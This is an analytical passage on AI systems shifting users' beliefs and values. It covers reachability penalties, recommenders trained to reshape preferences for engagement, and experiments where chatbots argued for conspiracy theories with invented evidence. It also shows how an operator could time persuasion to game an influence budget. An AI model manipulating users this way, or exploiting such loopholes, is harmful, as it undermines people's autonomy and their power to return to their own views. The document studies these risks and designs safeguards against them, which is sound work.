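The second clause allows for attachments that people can't give up and wouldn't want to. Being unable to stop caring about her child does not make a mother less self-governing. But under the same clause, converted Bob also meets the condition, since he has no wish to recover. The word "rationally" does not exclude him, because someone who has stopped reasoning well does not rationally judge it best to change either. Mele offers this only as a necessary condition, so meeting it does not establish that Bob's new outlook is autonomous.

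In his later theory, Mele instead holds that someone is compelled to have a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her own values. She is practically unable to shed a value if she cannot voluntarily bring about the conditions that would free her of it, and those conditions aren't going to arise without her. Mele calls such a value unsheddable.

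By this definition, a process that could restore Bob helps him only if he can start it or it will happen anyway. He would be freed if the system went silent, but he doesn't control that. So whether his belief is unsheddable depends on what the system will do next, and two men with identical psychologies could differ in this respect because the operators of their systems have different plans.

Mele objects here to irreversibility combined with bypassing. That seems right, and it explains why the biology tutor's effect is innocent even though it lasts. Weimer adds that forming a value well is not enough, because people also need continuing control over whether they keep it. If he is right, an operator can't establish that an influence is permissible with a single check at the time of the change.

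### Switching off a brain stimulator

The option-value argument also appears in medicine. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to a small region of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease and occasionally for severe psychiatric illness. In ablative surgery, they destroy a small amount of brain tissue instead. Defenders of stimulation argue that it is ethically safer because doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, whereas destroyed tissue does not grow back. Either treatment might affect mood and personality in ways that are hard to predict, so they prefer the one doctors can withdraw.

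The argument is good, but it applies only to the electrical current. Implanting the electrodes can cause bleeding or infection, and turning the device off does not undo that harm or return savings the patient spent during a stimulated mood. The patient also still has a powered implant and needs the clinic that maintains it. Some AI influence is similarly only partly reversible. If a wellbeing app's benefits last only as long as the subscription, users can easily lose them and may find it hard to leave.

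In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose case resembles Bob's. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. The doctors found no setting that gave him movement without mania. They switched the device off, judged him competent in that state, and asked him whether he wanted to live with it on or off. He chose stimulation, which meant admission to a psychiatric hospital.

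Reversibility helped here because it let the doctors bring back the unaffected patient and consult him. Being able to switch him back did not settle whose answer should count, so they needed a separate reason, his competence, for trusting one state over the other. It also mattered that the doctors controlled the switch. Bob's operator could consult Bob in the same way, but has little reason to.

### Measuring whether a state is still within reach

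Researchers on AI side effects have tried to turn reversibility into a number. Their typical problem is a robot told to carry a box across a room, which knocks over a vase on the way because its reward covers only the box. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019), add a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

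R(x → y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a number slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the world is already in y, a little less if y is a few steps away, and 0 if nothing can bring y about. If the robot is in state s and would have been in state b under the baseline, its penalty is

the average, over all states y, of max(R(b → y) − R(s → y), 0).

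The penalty counts every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been, but not those that have become easier to reach. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

Bob's case has only two states, ordinary and converted. With γ = 0.99, converting him lowers the reachability of ordinary Bob from 1 to 0.99, because leaving him alone for one step restores him. Averaged over the two states, the penalty is only 0.005. But the formula assumes that the system would follow the best available policy for getting him back. If the operator never leaves him alone, the reachability of ordinary Bob is 0 and the penalty is 0.5, a hundred times larger. The standard measure captures whether Bob can be restored, but protecting him requires a measure of what he can bring about himself, given how the system will behave.

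The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, a robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, and an assistant would have a reason to stop its user from changing her own mind. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, a robot that has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. Similarly, a tutor might correct a misconception, collect the reward and then bring the misconception back. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

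Applying such a measure to a mind would require a list of mental states, a way to tell which one a person is in, and a model of how each state leads to others. Somebody would also have to weight the states, because an unweighted average makes losing an old prejudice as bad as losing an old friendship.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built part of this for simulated users. They trained a neural network on users' past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. They scored each recommender by how far it moved users' preferences from "safe shifts", such as the changes that would occur under random recommendations. By this score, a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement did 35% worse than one that optimised only one step ahead, which did 40% worse than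 one penalised for shifting preferences.

The score measures distance from a trusted path, not whether users could get back onto it. The method could be extended by simulating a user whose preferences have shifted, switching the recommender off and checking whether the user returns to that path, but predicting this would require data on people who had stopped using the system. The model also represents preferences as a list of numbers, one for how much the user values each item. This may be enough for videos, but it leaves out a person's reasons.

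Kanwal and Tran propose a related aim, empowerment under uncertainty. The less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that keep her future options open. Researchers commonly measure empowerment by how strongly an agent's actions affect which states it can reach, and Kanwal and Tran want to extend the idea from the outside world to beliefs and preferences. This has the advantage of focusing on what the person can do, but they don't specify how the extension would work. Taken literally, it would also favour making people more impressionable, because someone who believes whatever he heard last can reach more states of mind than someone with firm commitments. Nobody should want an assistant to do that.

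### Designs that keep a way back open

A developer can do some useful things without any measure of reachability.

The simplest measure is to record people's reasons before a long course of influence begins. Nadia might write down why she supports her party and what would change her mind. Otherwise she could lose track of where she started, much as the Swedish voters studied by Hall and colleagues mostly failed to notice when researchers altered their survey answers. A record would let her see that her views have changed and check whether she can answer her old reasons. It works less well when the influence has changed how a person judges reasons, since Bob, once converted, would read his old notes as the work of a dupe. Nadia should also keep the record where the chatbot can't control which parts she sees.

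Periods without the system rely on its influence fading over time. One step is enough for Bob, but how long real people would need has to be measured in the persistence experiments. Such pauses have to be scheduled in advance, because the people who most need one may be the least willing to ask for it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook made participants less politically polarised and improved their reported well-being. The participants also followed the news less, so the break did more than remove an influence. Lower polarisation also does not show that they had returned to the views they held before joining. A pause will, and should, do little where the system persuaded someone with a good argument.

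Keeping opposing views accessible supports the premise that people will know more later. A news assistant could keep a person's former sources one click away, whatever her recent reading suggests about her tastes. This is easy to do and hard to object to, but it is a weak protection because, like keeping cake in the cafeteria, it protects only someone who still wants to look.

A trusted third party directly addresses the problem that the person judging the influence has been altered by it. Nadia could name her sister as someone who may call for a pause or a conversation if Nadia seems to have changed for the worse. Her sister hasn't been under the same influence, so she can notice what Nadia can't. But she may mistake a change she dislikes for a harmful one, so it seems wise to let her start a review without deciding its outcome. She is also less independent if she regularly talks to the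 same chatbot.

The last design fixes a standard in advance and judges the system by it, whatever the person says later. This leaves no doubt about which standard applies, but it risks lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences would probably encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

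*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) supports the worry with a mathematical model of a population whose AI assistants learn from users' past preferences. Across varied conditions, the more strongly the assistants anchored people to those preferences, the worse off the population was. One reason for concern is that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can change what people value in ways that an assistant cannot foresee from their history. The paper recommends that assistants update their picture of the user quickly. That would help someone who is growing, but it would recreate the original problem for Bob, because a fast-learning assistant would soon treat the conspiracy theorist's standards as Bob's.

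It seems better to commit in advance to a review procedure than to particular values. Nadia could decide now that every three months the chatbot will stop responding for two weeks, she will reread her reasons, and her sister will ask her about them. She would still be free to keep her new views. If she later objects to the procedure, how far her earlier decision may bind her is a question about consent, which also arises with advance directives in medicine.

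### Restoring an old view is influence too

When an AI system restores a person's old views, it is also changing what that person believes, so the restoration might seem to need the same justification as the original influence.

Whether arguing Nadia back to her old party counts as influence depends on the baseline. It reduces the total influence on her compared with a world in which she never met the chatbot, but adds to it compared with the chatbot going silent today. If she still holds her new views after a month of silence, a chatbot that tries to reverse them is campaigning again, this time for her old party. Somebody would also have to choose which of her earlier views to restore, since those she held last month may differ from those she held ten years ago.

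Restoring an earlier state can also destroy things. *Can You Undo It?* gives the example of an agent that undoes an edit by restoring a saved copy of the file, which erases the work a colleague has added since. After changing her mind, Nadia may have read widely, made friends and thought through other questions in light of her new position. Her old views take none of this into account, so restoring them could undo some of it.

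The objection is much weaker against a system that merely stops or lets people go back when they choose, as most of the designs above do. It applies with full force to a system that pushes people back, even if its operator calls this restoration. An operator sometimes owes people more than silence. If the chatbot told Nadia something false about her old party's tax plans, it should correct the claim because the claim was false. She may still stay with her new party after hearing the correction.

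## Whether changes made by AI persuasion fade or can be undone

If Nadia's chatbot is paused for two weeks, her new political views may fade or remain just as firm. Follow-up surveys in AI persuasion experiments give some idea of which to expect. Correction experiments measure restorability, which is whether a deliberate correction can remove a change that hasn't faded.

### One month and ten months later

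Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with an AI model instructed to argue for the policy, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked participants to rate the statement a month later.

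Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, the effect fell over a month from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another, so 36% and 42% of it remained. Other participants, who had only read a 200-word message by the same model, moved 6.1 points at first and 3.0 points after a month. Conversation was almost three points more persuasive than reading at first, but this advantage had nearly vanished a month later. The added effect of conversation may therefore be temporary, although the estimate for readers is too imprecise to rule out a modest lasting difference.

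Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. In September 2026 they invited everyone back, and 2,782 people again rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

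| Study and source of persuasion | Time until follow-up | Effect at once (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: AI conversation, first set | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| The same study: AI conversation, second set | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| The same study: AI-written message | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI conversation | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
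| The same study: human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The researchers had registered their plans for the main 2026 experiments in advance, but not for the follow-up. They reused the registered method of analysis, which left them less room to choose a favourable one afterwards.

Together, the two studies suggest that the loss slows down over time. If an effect kept losing 60% of what remained every month, a change of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 after five months and practically nothing after ten. Even the bottom of the 2026 interval is higher than that. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and sets of issues, but it fits a quick early loss followed by a small, lasting remainder. On these figures, a two-week pause would be too short, because a good part of the effect of even one conversation would remain when it ended.

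Both studies use a control group as the baseline, so an effect of zero would not show that people had returned to their original views. The figures are also averages, so a remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone stayed slightly changed, or that a few people changed sides permanently and the rest went back. The second possibility is much more worrying if the aim is to ensure that each person can return.

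### Moral judgements after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that did not fade at all. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the acts and made small talk for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

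The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had first rated an act above 5, and for severity if she had rated it below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. It argued for severity with only 26 of the returning participants, and their average rating of the acts discussed rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The average rating of the small-talk acts barely changed.

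This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. Ratings depend partly on mood and chance, so someone who gives an act an unusually high rating today will probably rate it lower on another day, and unusually low ratings tend to rise. The chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up, so it always pushed them in the direction they would have tended to move anyway.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the small-talk acts, which served as the comparison, into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group had changed five minutes later, which supports the immediate effect. By the two-week follow-up, the high ratings had fallen (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression. They argue that the persuasion lasted, since the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed steady over the same two weeks. But if the comparison ratings fell and the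 lowered ones did not, the gap between them shrank. Their check covers only the change from the second rating to the third. Testing whether the persuasion lasted requires comparing the total change from the first rating to the last for the persuasion and small-talk acts.

Their overall persuasion score has a similar weakness. For the acts the chatbot argued about, any move towards the middle of the scale counts as persuasion, whereas for the small-talk acts, rises and falls cancel out. After two weeks, the scores were 0.158 for the argued acts and 0.030 for the small-talk acts (p = 0.043, with two outliers removed). Drift towards the middle could account for some or all of that difference.

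The immediate effect is probably real, and some of it may well have lasted, but the claim that it grew over two weeks is doubtful. A larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of the argument would settle the matter. Calling the result a change in values also overstates it, because a student can judge one manager more leniently and still care about fairness as much as before. The conversations also shifted participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved, but the overall effect was no longer detectable two weeks later.

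### Why some changes might last longer than others

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured effects after different lengths of time. Teng and colleagues took their last measurement at two weeks, when the political effects might also have been strong.

How long persuasion lasts may also depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone whom a chatbot persuades to support a tax will meet opponents of the tax in the news and at work. The participants in Hong Kong probably didn't hear the other side of the case about the manager during the fortnight. If this is right, persuasion fades fastest on subjects that people keep arguing about, and lasts longest on private matters that they discuss only with the chatbot. That would be bad for users of AI companions, but none of these experiments tested the idea.

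Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, found a much more lasting effect. Believers in a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to a chatbot, which answered them with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth and was still as low two months later. One explanation is that the chatbot removed the believers' own grounds for the theory, so they had less reason to return to it. Another is that what people read later supports accurate beliefs. The use of facts cannot fully explain why the effect lasted, because the political conversations also contained many factual claims and their effects mostly faded.

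Psychologists have long held that attitudes last longer when people have thought the arguments through. In the 2026 comparison, the AI models sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people little time to object. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought the AI's effects might fade faster than those of the slower human persuaders. The AI's effects did not fade faster, but the human effect at follow-up was so close to zero that it is hard to compare the share of each effect that remained.

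### Whether a second conversation undoes the first

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, deliberately misled people and then tried to undo the effect. American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those whose ratings were between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and in the first two experiments allowed both chatbots to invent evidence.

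People who had heard the case for the theory then received a correction. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, and rebutted the false claims one by one. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time.

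The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Among those who were misled, average belief rose from about 55 to about 68 after the misleading conversation, then fell to about 49 after the correction. The second experiment, with 814 participants and the standard GPT-4o, had similar results. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4, ending about 3 points below where it started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

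This is good evidence that such beliefs can be restored, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The correction came within minutes of the falsehood, and the corrector knew exactly what the first chatbot had said. A friend trying to change Nadia's mind after her month of private conversations with an AI has neither advantage. The researchers also didn't measure beliefs again later, so the falsehood might outlast the correction. And people who have just confirmed that an AI misled them may understate how much they still believe the falsehood to avoid looking gullible.

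Whether the correction fully reversed the persuasion depends on the baseline. Participants who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below their starting belief in the theory in the first experiment and 3.2 points below it in the second, which is more than a full reversal relative to where they started. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below, so the misled and corrected participants still believed it more, by roughly six to ten points. The comparison isn't clean, because the chatbot that argued against the theory was trying to be as persuasive as possible, while the corrector only had to rebut particular claims. A better test would give the same correction to people who had never heard the misleading case.

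The misleading conversations also raised people's trust in AI and their belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed. The third rating covered only the theory discussed, so the correction may have left these other changes in place.

Rebutting false claims also works only when the AI has made some. In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. A change in values, such as Alice caring less about her health, may involve no false claims.

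### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Older research gives another reason for caution. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. They then explained that they had decided the scores beforehand, regardless of performance. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

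A likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A woman with a high score may recall that her friends always confide in her, and even after she learns the score was fake, this memory still seems to show that she is a good judge of people. When Ross and colleagues described this process to participants, as well as telling them the scores were fake, most of the false self-impressions went away.

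A related finding, the continued influence effect, is that people can keep relying on information after it has been retracted. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read reports of a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but less so if the correction came with another cause, such as arson. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, also conclude from the wider research that a correction works better when it fills the gap left by the false information.

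This may be why the corrective conversations did so well. The second chatbot told people worried about chemical spraying what the trails behind aircraft really are, which is more than a notice that the first chatbot lied. A notice alone can fail. In an experiment with a biased AI writing assistant, telling participants about the bias afterwards did not undo its effect.

But Costello and colleagues might also have missed some continued influence. They asked people directly how far they believed the theory, whereas continued influence shows up mainly in the inferences people draw. A participant could sincerely rate the theory as unlikely and still rely on one of its invented facts a week later when deciding whether to trust a government health campaign.

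### Correct answers without better judgement

Nadia would depend less on outside correction if talking with an accurate AI taught her to recognise falsehoods herself. Rani and colleagues tested this with news headlines and pictures, some real and some AI-generated. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without help.

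The chatbot raised accuracy on the items it discussed by about 21 percentage points, but it did not make people better judges. Between week 0 and week 4, their accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Over the same period, their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

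The experiment can't establish that the chatbot damaged people's judgement, because every participant used it and there was no group to show what four weeks of the same task would do without it. The researchers mention tiredness as a possible cause alongside dependence, and the partial recovery between sessions fits either. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited remained in the analysis. The finding that people did not improve is better supported, and it matters for easy return because someone whose false beliefs go away only when an AI argues with her still needs an AI for the next false belief.

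In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to identify fakes better before receiving help, while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to do worse. These are only correlations, and better judges may have had different conversations, but it would be easy to test a chatbot that asks guiding questions before giving its answer.

### What people do before the change fades

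Nadia's vote would still count even if her new political views faded a week later. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the American experiment, people who talked with a model that favoured Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose her than people whose model favoured Donald Trump. The corresponding differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and, under the standard instructions, 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland.

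These are stated intentions after a single conversation, and voters in real campaigns also see many other messages. Even so, persuasion just before an election could influence votes even if its effect fades within a month.

Donations provide a clearer case because participants gave away real money. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect. Participants' willingness to give had faded, but they had already given away the money from the first bonus. This would matter much more if an AI persuaded someone to give away their savings.

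Some actions follow belief less closely. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for the theory, they raised private belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and that rise could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, which leaves some time to correct a falsehood before they pass it on.

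### When the conversations continue

The persistence figures measure effects after one conversation, or after several in a single sitting. The political effects faded over months without further conversations, which someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect or build on it.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a person has one conversation a month about the same policy, that each conversation moves her 9 points, and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Her total shift then climbs towards

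9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points

just after each conversation, and falls back to 6 points just before the next. Every separate push fades, but she never gets closer than about 6 points to the view she would otherwise have held. If the conversations stopped, most of the shift would disappear.

The assumption that each conversation has the same effect is probably too strong, since people may get bored with an argument or start to resist it. Repetition could also strengthen the effect. Rani and colleagues cite research showing that people find a claim more believable after hearing it several times, even when they know enough to reject it. The lasting part of the effect might then grow with each conversation, and stopping the conversations would restore less of the person's former view.

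## Rate limits: bounding how far and how fast people are moved

Instead of relying on a person to recover from influence, a rule could limit the influence itself. Such a rule might limit any of four things:

- Distance: how far she is, at a given moment, from where she would have been under the baseline.
- Speed: how much that distance changes from one step to the next.
- Total influence: the distance added up over a whole period.
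- Exposure: how long or how often she uses the system, whatever it does to her.

These limits are easy to confuse, and a system can keep to one of them while badly breaking another.

### Safe shifts in a simulated feed

The "safe shifts" score that Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated recommenders in 2022 measures distance. Safe shifts are changes in taste that the researchers trust not to be especially harmful, but the researchers don't specify which changes are good.

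A list of numbers u_t represents a user's preferences at step t, and a list x_t of the same length represents the item she picks. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written x_t · u_t, gives the item's value to her. Let s_t be the preferences she would have had at that step on the safe path. The distance is then

D = the sum, over all steps t, of the expected value of (x_t · u_t − x_t · s_t).

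D is how much more she values the things she picks than she would have valued them on the safe path. If a gambling clip is worth 8 to her now and would have been worth 1 on the safe path, that step adds 7 to D.

D therefore reflects a change only through the items she picks. If a feed of cooking videos also makes her distrust doctors, D stays the same as long as her videos have nothing to do with doctors. D can also be negative, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

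Carroll and colleagues use two safe paths. In the first, which they call very crude, preferences never change. The second would ideally show how preferences develop in people who can take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead use the preferences that users develop when a recommender shows them random items.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users all started near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably in two other regions, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving people there. They tested the short-horizon recommender, the one trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement, and a penalised one. The penalised recommender also used reinforcement learning, but its reward gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items under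 users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

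The unpenalised long-horizon recommender moved users into one small region and got the most engagement, but the items they chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. With the random feed as the safe path, D is about 8.6 for this recommender, 3.7 for the short-horizon one and 0.7 for the penalised one.

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising. With initial preferences as the safe path, the penalised recommender's D is −0.9, which means that people's former selves would have valued the items more than their present selves did. The recommender was partly serving its users' former tastes, a mild form of the lock-in that comes from judging by people's initial preferences.

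The penalty also discourages influence without capping it, so a recommender would still move people a long way if that gained enough engagement.

A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise with the model trained on users' past choices. The learned model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But for the unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model, it estimated D at about 5.0, when the true value was 8.2. A company that had set a cap of 6 would have approved this recommender. The method may therefore be accurate enough to choose between two recommenders before it is accurate enough to enforce a cap. Even the ranking comes from simulated users, in an environment the researchers designed to reward moving people.

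### A budget and a cap

Kanwal and Tran propose hard limits under the name of bounded influence. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at step t, and let Δ(t) be the distance between what one would expect them to be under the system and under the baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | system], E[θ_t | baseline]).

A system is admissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is the influence budget for the whole period. δ_max limits how far the system may move a person from the baseline, not how fast, because Δ(t) compares her with the baseline at the same moment rather than with where she was one step earlier. Kanwal and Tran nevertheless present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, and describe it as the largest shift the system may cause in a single step.

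Suppose, for example, the baseline stays at 0. Policy A moves a person by 0.01 at every step, so she reaches 1 at step 100. Policy B leaves her at 0 until step 100 and then moves her to 1 in a single step.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at step 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest move in one step | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sum of distances over the period | 50.5 | 1 |
| Under a distance cap of 0.05 | Breaks the cap at step 6 | Breaks the cap at step 100 |
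| Under a speed cap of 0.05 | Allowed | Forbidden |

An actual speed limit would apply to the change in the gap. If g(t) is the person's position under the system minus her position under the baseline, the limit is

|g(t) − g(t − 1)| ≤ ρ for every t,

where ρ is the largest permitted change per step. This formula also covers a system that holds someone still while she would otherwise have changed, because the gap grows then too.

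A distance cap also limits speed, but loosely. Someone who must stay within 0.05 of the baseline can move at most 0.1 in one step, from one edge of the permitted range to the other. A speed cap does not limit distance, since a person who moves 0.05 per step in the same direction is 5 units away after 100 steps. Protecting people from both large and fast changes therefore requires both caps.

Because the budget counts how long a person spends away from the baseline, policy A uses 50 times as much of it as policy B, although both leave her in the same place. A late jump uses little of the budget, whereas policy B would have used 100 if it had jumped at step 1 and left her there. An operator with a fixed budget would therefore do best to save its influence for the end of the period, and a campaign chatbot that converts voters on the day before an election would use hardly any. To prevent this,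 the accounting period should continue well past the moment when the operator benefits from the influence.

Both of Kanwal and Tran's limits also compare averages. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push an undecided person, who starts at 0, one unit left or right. Her expected position is still 0, so Δ(t) is 0 and the feed satisfies any cap, even though it is certain to move her. Comparing the whole range of outcomes under the system and the baseline, as the rule forbidding all influence does, would reveal the difference.

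### The case for going slowly

A limit on size or speed can't distinguish Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories from the nudge that gets Diana off the couch, because the two changes could be equally large and fast. The argument for limits must therefore be that they make mistakes less harmful when nobody knows yet whether a change is good.

Slower influence gives people time to reflect and to consult others. If Nadia's chatbot had taken a year to persuade her to support the rival party, she would have had more chances to check its claims, argue with her brother and read her usual newspaper. A cooling-off period before an important decision would have some of the same benefits.

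A speed limit also gives the operator time to detect harm, but without regular reviews it only postpones the harm. Before someone stops it, a harmful tendency can move people by at most the permitted speed multiplied by the time it takes to notice and respond. With a limit of 1 point a week and a review every three months, a system can move people about 13 points before anyone looks.

A rate limit protects people least against the habits and attachments that last longest. If a rule limits each month's new push to 2 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, as in the earlier calculation, the total stays below about 3.3 points. If nothing fades, the same rule allows 24 points in a year.

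In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai warned that even AI systems that try to serve their users could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and Dai suggested that human values may have the same weakness. People's moral judgments might then become essentially random. An assistant might also, at its user's request, find a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

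One reply is that people can reason explicitly, so they may notice that a situation is unfamiliar and distrust their first reactions. Dai thought it plausible that such reasoning would eventually reach the right judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, but expected it to go wrong often in the short and medium run. If that is correct, people need time to reach those judgements.

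But Dai's argument covers more than persuasion. An assistant that never argues for anything could still change its user's circumstances faster than his values can adapt, by making him very rich or giving him control over other people. A limit on how fast his preferences change would not prevent this. The argument also rests on an analogy with machine learning, so it provides no figure for how fast is too fast.

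### When slowness does harm

A rate limit could delay urgent changes of mind. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a corrective conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 15.4 points within minutes. Under a limit of 2 points a week, the same change would take about eight weeks, which would be too slow for someone about to refuse a cancer treatment because of something a chatbot told her.

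An exception for accurate information would help. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate constraint, epistemic integrity, which applies to the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If ℰ(b) measures how far a belief b is from the evidence, the expected error may not rise from one step to the next:

E[ℰ(b at step t + 1)] ≤ ℰ(b at step t).

This constraint doesn't limit speed, so a rule could exempt corrections that satisfy it from the speed limit. Kanwal and Tran restrict the constraint to factual errors, because moral disagreements have no comparable standard of accuracy, and they advise caution where evidence is limited. If applied strictly at every step, the constraint would rule out some ordinary teaching. A tutor who tells a child that you can't take 5 from 3, planning to introduce negative numbers next year, may be adding a small error on purpose. Accuracy alone isn't enough for an exemption,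 since Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot can mislead people with well-chosen true facts.

Slow influence can also be harder to notice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether small biases build up when people work with a biased AI model. They showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers exaggerated the bias and gave that answer 65% of the time.

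New participants then judged 300 sets alongside the model. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change their mind. The main measure was the answer they gave before seeing the model's for that set. These participants chose "more sad" for 49.9% of sets before working with the model, 50.7% in the first block with it, and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

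The drift is less than 0.04 percentage points per set of faces, too small for anyone to notice. Glickman and Sharot report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. Policy A in the worked example moves a person in the same way, and a speed cap would allow it.

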